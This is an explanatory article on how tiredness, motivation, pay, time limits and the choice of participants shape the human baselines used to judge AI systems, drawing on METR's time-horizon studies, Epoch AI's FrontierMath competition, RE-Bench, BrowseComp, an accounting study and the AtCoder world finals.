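# Fatigue, stakes and stamina in the human baselines used to judge AI

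## Human baselines and the condition of the people in them

A human baseline is the score or completion time of a group of people on the same tasks that evaluators give to an AI system. Any claim that a system performs "at human level" or "better than humans" relies on such a baseline. The people may be crowdworkers answering questions at home, or skilled programmers whom an evaluator such as METR pays to attempt long tasks. In medicine, the comparison is often a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same cases under set conditions. In each of these groups, people's scores depend partly on their ability and partly on their condition during the test, including how tired or bored they are and how much they have at stake.

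Such claims are now routine. On the launch page of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model beat the foundation's human baseline for efficient play on 96% of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test that takes place in unfamiliar environments. He describes this as effectively human parity. The baseline comes from particular people who played under particular conditions, and the percentage might well be different with other people, or with the same people at the end of a long day.

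### Which humans, under what conditions

Test conditions can change whether a model beats the human baseline, even when nobody is tired. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same 960 questions about pictures to 20 AI models and to people under four viewing conditions. When people saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they answered 66.9% of the questions correctly. When they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked, they answered 81.0% correctly. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the lower score, but only six beat the higher one.

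Most published baselines come with too little detail for a reader to tell which sort of figure they are. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) of this type. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and only one stated a time limit. For V\*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while people in the easiest of the four conditions scored 60.6%. The comparison is rough, because the question sets and answer formats differ and people looking at a fixed-size picture may have been unable to see the target. Still, the 38-point difference is larger than most of the human–machine gaps people argue about.

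The choice of people matters as much. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people and more than 40 AI configurations decide whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%. The human side of the comparison could be any of these:

| Human figure | Accuracy | Kimi K3's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
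| Crowdworkers who listed English-language expertise | 68.5% | 26.0 |
| Crowdworkers without it | 69.0% | 25.5 |
| Top half of annotators after screening for attention | 78.5% | 16.0 |
| Local linguistics students | 80.8% | 13.7 |
| Majority vote, drawn from 48 annotators | 86.2% | 8.3 |
| Best single annotator | 95.7% | −1.2 |

The majority vote is a panel score, meaning one score made from several experts' answers by vote, by discussion, or by counting a task as solved if anyone solved it. The last row shows the best of 73 people, whose score probably reflects luck as well as skill, because each person annotated only 48 comments and one mistake lowers a score by about two points. On the other hand, that annotator's comments seem to have been hard, because the best model scored 89.9% on them.

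Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, would fix the answer to "which humans". They want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and they would rank the system by the percentage of that sample it outperforms. This leaves rest, pay and motivation open, and a percentile is quite sensitive to them. If a third of the sample has stopped trying, a system gets past that third without having to be any good. (The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) does include the testing conditions of the human participants, along with their number, qualifications and recruitment.)

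### Ability, state and their neighbours

Ability is what a person can do on a task when they are rested and willing and have enough time. State is the person's temporary condition during the test, including tiredness, motivation and pressure. Fatigue, one part of state, is a temporary fall in performance or willingness to work caused by earlier work or lack of sleep.

Researchers measure fatigue by how much performance drops and by how tired people say they feel, and the two measures do not always agree. *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue* (Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn, 2021) reserves the word "fatigability" for a measured drop in performance over a period of work, and treats the sensation of fatigue, such as the felt need for rest, separately. In *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* (Simon, Takács and colleagues, 2020), 41 young adults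 judged which ear had received a tone first, in four runs of about two minutes each. By the fourth run they needed a gap between the tones about 18 milliseconds longer than in the first, but this decline had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the change in how tired they said they felt. Asking participants whether they are tired is therefore a poor substitute for tracking how their scores change with time on task, meaning how long they have been working without a real break. In watch-keeping and monitoring jobs, the decline in detecting rare signals as the watch goes on is called the vigilance decrement.

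Boredom can produce the same decline in scores. The standard distinction attributes fatigue to overload and boredom to underload, but Simon and colleagues find the line blurred enough to count boredom as a special type of fatigue. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026), in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, object to that sort of grouping because a drop in score may reflect boredom, sleepiness or a reward too small for the effort, and researchers who ask only about fatigue will miss these other causes. The states do tend to occur together. In *A Comparison of Experimental Methods to Induce Mental Fatigue*, the tasks that made people tired also made them, on average, sleepier, more bored and less motivated. Offering a reward does not separate the causes cleanly either, since motivation also reduces mental fatigue. For a human baseline, it is often enough to know that the score fell temporarily;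 the exact cause matters when someone wants to prevent the drop.

Stamina is much the same as what economists call cognitive endurance, which *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Reyes, 2023) defines as the ability to sustain performance on a demanding mental task over time. It differs from skill, because two people may answer the first ten questions equally well and the last ten very differently. It also responds to training. *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital* (Brown, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 1,600 Indian primary school pupils. In the 2022 working paper of the same study, practice in sustained effortful thinking raised school performance by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations, even when the practice had no subject content. Stamina can vary greatly between people. When Holgado and colleagues kept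 participants at a mental task until their performance fell below an undisclosed threshold, some lasted 9 minutes and others 120.

Stakes are what a person gains or loses by doing well or badly, in money, reputation or consequences for others. Good pay raises the stakes only if it depends on performance. Hartmann paid well, giving the students a flat 30 Swiss francs and the crowdworkers £15 an hour, a very high rate for the platform. But neither sum depended on accuracy, so the financial stakes were close to nil. A surgeon on a fixed salary still has high stakes, because a mistake can harm the patient.

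Low effort and low ability are the hardest pair to tell apart, because a wrong answer looks the same either way. Distinguishing them requires giving the person a reason to try, which improves their results only if they were not trying before. Without that test, evaluators look for signs of effort. Hartmann included in each set four comments that made sense only to someone who opened the surrounding discussion, and screened out people who scored below chance on them. A related problem arises with censored attempts, which end because the person gives up or reaches a time limit before solving the task. A censored attempt shows that the person had not succeeded by then, but not whether more time would have been enough.

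### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence from performance, and the distinction applies to this problem. Chaz Firestone (2020) takes it from the linguist Noam Chomsky in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (PNAS). Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. The error comes from limits of memory and attention, which Firestone calls performance constraints.

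Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds have learned to work around such constraints. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface, so poor motor control may be hiding what they know. Allowing for constraints can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one with sign language, and it still failed to acquire the syntax. Firestone wants similar "species-fair" comparisons of people and machines, and mostly argues for making allowances for the machines. For example, image classifiers must choose from a fixed list of labels, which can make them seem absurd when they label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

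The argument also applies to humans. Tiredness, boredom and indifference to the result can keep people's answers from reflecting what they know. But ability, as defined above, is a more modest notion than competence, which is an idealisation that ignores limits of memory and attention. Ability is a score that a real person could get on a good day, with those limits in place. We can therefore ask how the participants would have done after a night's sleep without imagining people who never lose the thread of a long sentence.

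### Splitting the observed gap

Write M for the machine's score, H for the score the people actually got, and A for the score they would have got at their full ability. Then

M − H = (M − A) + (A − H)

The observed gap always equals the gap in ability plus the shift due to state. An ordinary evaluation can't separate the two because it measures M and H but not A.

Suppose people take a long test and score 70% in the first half, while they are fresh, and 58% in the second, for an average of 64%. An AI system scores 67% throughout, which is realistic if evaluators present each question separately, as Hartmann did, so that nothing carries over between questions. The system is 3 points ahead of people's average, but 3 points behind their score when fresh and 9 points ahead of their score in the second half. If 70% is a fair estimate of people's ability, the system is 3 points less able than they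 are, and it leads by 3 only because their condition lowered their average by 6. The headline "AI beats humans, 67 to 64" would then be wrong about who is better at the task, even though the scores are accurate.

The example assumes that both halves of the test are equally hard and that people don't improve with practice. If the second half had harder questions, some of the 12-point fall was not due to fatigue. If people improved with practice, fatigue lowered their scores by more than 12 points, and practice offset part of the loss. The averages also hide differences in stamina. The same 58% could come from half the people staying at 70% while the other half fell to 46%. Late in the test, the system would then score below the steady group and 21 points above the other.

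### People at their best and people at work

Whether 70% or 64% is the right figure depends on the target quantity, which is the exact human performance a study sets out to estimate. Two common targets are what people can do at their best and what they do on an ordinary working day. Industrial psychologists call these maximum and typical performance, after a 1988 paper by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli, and the two can differ a lot.

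In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007), 138 students spent an hour and a half looking up computer-hardware prices on two retailers' websites. Each worked alone in a room with access to games and the open internet. After about 45 minutes, the experimenter returned and watched for five minutes. The students entered 0.65 correct prices a minute before the visit, 0.87 during it and 0.70 after it. They spent 70%, 82% and 59% of those periods, respectively, on the task. Because the visit came halfway through the session, rest cannot explain the increase; the students had been able to work faster but had not done so. The students who did best under observation were also not reliably the best alone. Scores in the observed period correlated 0.65 with scores in the first unobserved period and 0.49 with scores in the second, so no single correction factor would convert one kind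 of baseline into the other. The students were doing a dull laboratory task and were observed only briefly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

When a claim is about people at their best, tiredness is a confound, meaning a difference between the compared groups, other than the one of interest, that also affects the score. Testing doctors at the end of a night shift reveals little about whether a system has passed the limits of human skill in diagnosis. When a claim is about ordinary work, tiredness is part of what the study is measuring. A hospital deciding whether a system would miss fewer tumours than its present staff needs to know how those staff perform, night shifts included, and a baseline of fresh, closely observed doctors would give it the wrong answer. The tiredness must also be of the right kind and amount. An hour of online piecework with nothing at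 stake tires and bores people too, but it is very little like a radiologist's working day.

The decomposition covers both cases if T, the human score under the target condition, takes the place of A:

M − H = (M − T) + (T − H)

The first bracket is the comparison the study is meant to measure, and the second is the bias. In the invented example, suppose the target is an ordinary day, when people average 64%, but the evaluators test only fresh people, who score 70%. The bias is now 64 − 70 = −6 points, so a system that beats the ordinary worker by 3 points appears to lose by 3.

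### Baselines that flatter people

Human baselines may therefore be biased in favour of the human side. Unusual stakes can cause this, because people who know they have a large audience may prepare and concentrate more than they ever would at work. Pressure can also make people perform worse, so the direction of the effect is not certain in advance. Hand-picking participants can also favour the human side, and adjusting for rest or motivation will not remove that bias, because hand-picking changes who takes the test.

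*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, has a human baseline of 24 experts with directly relevant research experience. Each was paid to read in the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the baseline is the best attempt. If two experts are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the better score will on average be about 0.56 standard deviations above their mean. Using the best attempt is sensible for asking whether a system can match very good researchers on a good day, but it would be misleading for asking whether the system matches a typical researcher. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the general habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence "anthropofabulation".

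Evaluators sometimes raise the human baseline to correct for participants who were not trying. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 517 people on small grid-world puzzles and used the 80th percentile of human scores on each problem as the baseline, because they judged that the spread in scores often reflected effort more than capability. People scored well ahead of the AI models. The significance of that lead depends on whether the researchers are right about the spread. If most of it was effort, the 80th percentile is close to what a typical participant could have done. But if much of it was ability, the baseline describes someone who did better than four in five participants, and it may be a score that no single participant achieved, since the percentile is calculated separately for each problem.

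## What AI evaluations report about their human participants

Readers can more easily judge whether participants were trying when evaluators publish how they paid people, how long they gave them and what happened to anyone who wanted to stop. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons between people and AI models mean little without such detail, and offer a reporting checklist. A few evaluations include enough detail to work out whether the conditions raised or lowered the human result. They contain little about tiredness but a good deal about pay, time limits and giving up.

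### METR's time horizon

The fullest record of human participants comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a command line) completes with a 50% success rate. Because the measure depends on human completion times, anything that makes people faster, slower or more likely to quit changes the result for every model.

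The 2025 study used 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 were single steps that take a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

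p(success) = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. Its predicted success rate is 65% on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks, and 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes. The gap is similar for real models, whose 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

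The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t. If every task length is too short by a third, every model's horizon is also too short by a third, but the rate at which horizons grow over the years does not change. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single horizon. In the 2025 study, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

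### Pay, speed bonuses and giving up

METR's contractors were software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended a highly ranked university. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task, plus a bonus for completing it and another for finishing faster than other contractors.

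METR used 286 successful attempts out of about 460 on HCAST. That is 62%, but METR also dropped some attempts for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, so it is not quite a success rate. A second count in the same paper, which includes RE-Bench, gives 286 successes in 558 attempts, or 51%. On the longer tasks people often succeeded less than half the time. METR's own employees, who did the tasks lasting a few seconds, succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

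Kwa and colleagues think some of the many skilled people who failed lacked expertise in the particular task, while others gave up for reasons that are hard to reconstruct, possibly interruptions or boredom. They also blame their own payment scheme. METR mainly wanted to know how long successful attempts took, so it rewarded success and speed, and a contractor who was stuck could earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task. For example, it would make sense for a contractor with a one-in-five chance of finishing a hard task to quit if an easy one offered a near-certain bonus.

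METR calculates the length of a task from successful attempts only. It uses the geometric mean of their completion times (for n times, the nth root of their product), because human completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale around a typical value. To see the effect of leaving out the failures, suppose five qualified programmers start the same task and would need 2, 4, 6, 12 and 20 hours to finish it.

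| What happens | Times that count, in hours | Task length, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works until the task is done | 2, 4, 6, 12, 20 | 6.5 |
| The evaluators stop everyone at eight hours | 2, 4, 6 | 3.6 |
| The six-hour programmer also quits early for an easier bonus | 2, 4 | 2.8 |

The same AI agent, if it solves half of all tasks like this one, has a horizon of 6.5 hours by the first calculation and 2.8 hours by the last. Counting only successes therefore makes people look faster than they are and the AI system look weaker. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives a more extreme example. A task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100, because only attempts finished within the eight-hour limit would count.

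The real effect seems to be smaller than in the invented example. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A two-hour horizon would become about two and a half to three hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, much as expected from the formula.

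However, the growth rate is unaffected only if the shortfall is about the same at every task length. Kwa and colleagues suspect it is larger on long tasks, where more people failed. The horizons of the newest models, which depend most on those tasks, would then be the most understated, and true growth would be faster than measured. The stronger contractors may also have taken the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

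### A human horizon of an hour and a half

METR applied the same calculation to people's success rates as to models' and got a human time horizon of around 1.5 hours. One would expect about eight hours for people who were allowed to work that long. Taken literally, the result means that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken experienced professionals in the spring of 2025.

Kwa and colleagues do not believe this reading. They think the figure is artificially low because the payment scheme seemed to cause so many of the failures. The last row of the table above shows how this happens. Two of the five programmers finish a task rated at 2.8 hours, and this 40% success rate puts the group's horizon below 2.8 hours, even though three of the five would have finished within the eight hours allowed. Quitting lowered both the success rate and the task's rating.

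Quitting therefore has opposite effects in the two calculations. It makes people look faster when their completion times are used to measure a model, because slow attempts drop out, but it counts against them when the evaluation reports their success rate. To tell which way the comparison is biased, a reader needs to know how the evaluators treated the abandoned attempts, not just that many participants gave up.

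It is still unknown how much of the gap between 1.5 and 8 hours is due to pay. Some people lacked the expertise, and the study had no comparison group on a flat hourly rate. Kwa and colleagues' explanation is plausible, partly because the pay scheme gave people an obvious reason to leave, but it is a judgement about why people quit, which the study did not measure.

### Context, overhead and instructions

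The METR contractors had never seen the code they worked on, which shifts the baseline in the opposite direction. In a small side test, METR gave contractors a handful of real problems from one of its own code repositories, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The ratios are rough because there were so few cases, but even the smallest is far larger than the 28 to 47% correction for failed attempts.

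This is why METR warns on its web page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its task lengths probably overestimate how long experts would take to do equivalent work in their day-to-day jobs. Whether that is a bias depends on what is being estimated. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, so its measurement should include the effect of unfamiliarity. In a claim about replacing the people who already run a project, including that effect would make the AI system look much better than it is.

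On short tasks, much of the clock time isn't spent on the problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help to explain a result in Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI systems, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily. If a ten-minute task is mostly instructions, its length is a poor guide to how hard it is. (Nguyen and Fithian do not test this explanation.)

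### Longer tasks, fewer measured people

METR has since had to lengthen its tests as models improved. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and revised 53 others, including 26 whose human time estimates changed. It also moved the evaluations to different software.

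But METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of tasks in the whole set use an expert's estimate instead of measured times, because nobody produced a usable measurement or too few people succeeded. In the original study, researchers had to estimate times for 21 of 169 tasks. The human baseline for the longest tasks is therefore mostly an informed guess about how long people would take. Such guesses aren't distorted by participants getting tired or quitting, but they have other problems.

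The HCAST contributor describes one of them. Nobody completed the task under METR's standard conditions, so the estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had to recruit. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours, an incentive that makes tasks look longer and therefore makes models look better. The contributor insists that the report was honest but is uneasy about the incentive, and points out that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

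When the contributor dropped the estimated tasks and repeated METR's 2025 analysis, the trend barely changed, which is reassuring about the 2025 result. The contributor tentatively suggested that METR had estimated the task lengths well, or that the models of the time almost never solved the estimated tasks, so errors in their lengths had little influence on the curves. The second explanation no longer applies to newer models, so such errors could now affect the results. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the number literally, partly because so many of the long tasks have guessed times. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above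 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The gap exists partly because measuring people is expensive. A METR researcher replied to the contributor that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on human attempts and wished it had human attempts for every task. One attempt at a 32-hour task takes most of a specialist's working week, and evaluators need several attempts per task.

In November 2026 METR published a further revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse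 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Completion time is a less natural measure for such tasks, because nobody can say exactly when a judgement about an argument is finished.

### A mathematics competition with prizes

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to motivate people differently, with a competition. Its FrontierMath benchmark has 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate exercises to questions that leading mathematicians find hard. For the *FrontierMath competition*, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, Epoch AI promised each participant $150, with a prize pool of $10,000 for the top performers. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts came. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no AI tools.

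Epoch AI later listed the prizes as $1,000 for the winning team, $800 for the second and $400 for the third. If each team shared its prize, members of the winning team received $200 to $250 each, not much more than the $150 that everyone else received. The promised pool of $10,000 fits better if every member of a winning team got the full sum, since three teams of four or five would then have received between $8,800 and $11,000. That would have been a substantial incentive for an afternoon's work. The participants' standing among local mathematicians was also at stake.

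The average team solved 19% of the 23 problems, or about four and a half. OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium setting, solved 22%, or five, which put it about half a problem ahead of the average team. The best teams solved 26%, or six. Together, the eight teams solved 35%, or eight, counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch AI regards the 35% as too generous, because the teams had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one, and the 19% as somewhat too low.

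Gaps in expertise and a short time limit probably held the teams back. None of the eight had experts in all four advanced subjects. If members split up the problems and worked separately, the four and a half hours gave them about 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time per problem. In a survey afterwards, respondents said they had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks people might have done substantially better with more time, whereas the model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

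The scoring rules may also have lowered the percentage. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem they solved, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each subject in which they had at least one correct answer. A team trying to win the prize would sometimes leave an easy problem for a harder one, or spread its effort over more subjects. Epoch AI reasonably wanted answers across a range of mathematics, but it reported the share of problems solved, which is not quite what the teams were trying to maximise.

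On the other hand, Epoch AI had chosen problems to suit the participants. It also tried to convert the results into a baseline for the full benchmark, which has fewer research-level problems, by reweighting them by difficulty. This gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the teams combined, and Epoch AI settled on a range of 30 to 50%. It was right not to be confident in the method, because the same reweighting predicts about 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the method inflates human scores by the same proportion, the range would fall to about 15 to 27%.

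These scores don't describe today's AI systems, because models several generations newer than o4-mini now far outperform it. Epoch AI also corrected errors in the benchmark in June 2026, which makes older and newer results harder to compare. As far as published records show, nobody has repeated the competition with the corrected problems, so the only human results to compare newer models with are still those from that one afternoon in 2025.

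### Twelve accountants

A more recent study, in accounting, found a much wider gap. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the company Mercor had 12 licensed accountants each complete four month-end closing exercises. They had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table. They scored about 37% on average, and even the best of them did worse than Claude Opus 5, which scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts. The model took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the human attempts lasted between 30 minutes and three hours.

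The tasks were simplified versions of those in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark that Mercor built with the finance-software company Ramp. Mercor had originally designed them to make models fail. They contain realistic but well-hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking a single number can ruin most of the answer. If a result depends on ten numbers, someone who gets each one right 98% of the time will get all ten right 82% of the time, while someone who gets each one right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time. A modest loss of concentration, from boredom or a wish to be finished, could therefore greatly lower the score.

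Barton's summary doesn't give enough detail to tell whether there was such a loss. It doesn't give the accountants' pay, a time limit, the order of the tasks or the breaks between them, and it mentions no bonus for accuracy. Four tasks at these lengths add up to somewhere between two and twelve hours of work. The summary compares a cost of $10.35 for each scoring criterion the accountants met with $0.21 for the model, but the human figure is based on the median wage of American accountants, not what the participants earned. Low effort could only have lowered the human score, but it is unclear by how much.

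The participants' scores give some evidence that effort wasn't the main problem. The task writers expected junior accountants to average 30% and mid-level ones 55%, and the participants' average fell between the two. Barton calls them junior, though they averaged about five and a half years of experience. If they count as junior, they did slightly better than expected, but if they are closer to mid-level, they fell up to 18 points short, which effort or unfamiliar conditions might explain. They also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, which Barton acknowledges made the tasks harder.

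Correcting for the test conditions could not plausibly close a gap of 63 points, and the accountants could at best have tied the model's perfect score. The conditions might still affect the size of the models' advantage and the date they took the lead. o3 passed the human average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. If rested, well-motivated accountants would have averaged 60%, o3's apparent lead could be a result of the conditions, but GPT-5 would still be ahead.

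Mercor has a commercial interest here. It recruits specialists for contract work and uses their help to produce benchmarks and data. Fortune (2026) found that its advertised rates ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to as much as $150 for finance experts. Barton argues that some benchmark tasks now need many experts working together for tens of hours, which is the kind of labour Mercor supplies. Barton also warns against concluding that accountants are replaceable, and says that the tasks happened to test what models do best. But Mercor wrote the tasks, chose the participants and published the result, so an independent repetition with stated pay and hours would be useful.

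### Time limits and persistence

Changing the time limit alone can reverse a comparison between humans and AI. In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues introduced RE-Bench, which tests both on seven research problems, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster. They collected 71 attempts from 61 human experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

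The 32-hour result is the best of several separate attempts, none of which lasted 32 hours. It therefore shows what several fresh experts can achieve between them, but not how one expert holds up over four long days. The eight-hour result does include whatever fatigue builds up in a working day. Even so, people gained more from extra time than the agents did, presumably because many of them were still getting to know the problem at two hours.

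RE-Bench also handled giving up better than HCAST. The experts were told to get the highest score they could in a fixed eight hours, so they had no target to hit and no reason to rush. When METR later used these tasks for its time horizon, it set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours, including those whose attempts were unsuccessful. However, the experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The 2024 ranking is also out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on a set of tasks that includes RE-Bench, which suggests that the experts no longer have an advantage at eight hours.

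BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in April 2025, tests persistence more than expertise. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find on the web. The question writers also tried to answer one another's questions without AI assistants, and they could declare a question unsolvable after two hours of searching. They attempted 1,255 questions, declared 888 unsolvable and answered the other 367. Of those answers, 317 matched the official ones, or about 25% of all attempts.

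The 888 abandoned questions are censored attempts, so the 25% is not the limit of human ability. Two hours of fruitless searching is tedious, and participants were allowed to give up just when many people would want to. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent built for long web searches, answered about half of the questions, and newer models have scored well above that. Part of the machine's lead comes from continuing to search, which is a real advantage for anyone who needs the answer but is different from being better at finding things.

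Job applicants have more to lose by stopping than the people in these studies, who risked little. In January 2026, Tristan Hume, an engineer at Anthropic, described a take-home test the company had used since early 2024 to hire engineers who make code run faster. More than a thousand candidates had taken it. They had four hours, later reduced to two, to speed up a program for a simulated computer chip, and they could use AI tools. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants in the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the strongest applicants, and Anthropic had to replace the test.

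The applicants wanted a job, so indifference probably doesn't explain these scores, though nerves may have hurt some of them and others may have taken the test after a full day at work. The time limit was still decisive. Hume reported that the best people could outperform Claude Opus 4.5 when given unlimited time, and Anthropic published the old test as an open challenge. He reported this in January 2026, before several more capable models came out.

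## Public contests between people and machines

Anthropic's job applicants had more at stake than most participants in AI evaluations, and finalists in a public contest often have more still. These finalists compete for money and a title in front of an audience, under published rules that usually state the time limit and the prizes. But a contest has few participants, is seldom repeated in the same form, and has no control condition, such as an equally good group attempting the same problems after a week's rest. Like a medical case report on a single patient, it can provide very informative details but can't establish how large an effect is in general.

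### A tired winner in Tokyo

The Japanese company AtCoder runs programming competitions and invites its best contestants to an annual final in Tokyo. In the heuristic division, everyone works on one optimisation problem that is too hard to solve exactly, and the best approximate solution wins. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* (2025) lists a duration of ten hours, a first prize of 500,000 yen and OpenAI as the sponsor. OpenAI also entered its own system, which worked without human help. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known online as Psyho, beat it by about 9.5%. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), he scored about 1.81 trillion points and the system about 1.65 trillion.

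In a post quoted by Research in Poland (2025), Dębiak estimated that he had slept ten hours in the previous three days and called himself completely exhausted. heise online links this to several competitions over the same three days. The system led for most of the contest, but he overtook it at the last moment, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. He was evidently still finding improvements after about nine hours, though he may have been working more slowly than at the start. Contestants can keep their best program while they try to improve it, so in this format fatigue slows the rise of a score but need not lower it.

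Nobody knows what Dębiak would have scored after three good nights' sleep, but this hardly matters for the question of ability. Tiredness can lower a person's score but can't raise it above what they would get at full ability. Since Dębiak beat the machine while tired, his score at full ability would also be higher than the machine's, and he would presumably have won by more if rested.

A defeat is harder to interpret. If M is greater than H, then A could be on either side of M, and the machine is ahead in ability only if

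M − H > A − H

To show that it would have beaten the person in good condition, a machine has to win by more than the person's condition took off their score. If Dębiak had lost by 9.5%, his supporters could have blamed his lack of sleep, and nothing in the contest would have proved them wrong.

The inference from a win assumes that luck didn't decide the result. A problem can happen to suit one contestant, and the AI system had only one run, which may have been a poor one. The win also involved only one exceptional programmer and one system, in July 2025. It is strong evidence that the best human programmer was still at least as good as the machine at that sort of problem, but almost no evidence about ordinary programmers.

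### The same final a year later

OpenAI's systems won both divisions in July 2026. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people, but that the system still won by a wide margin. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days of work to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

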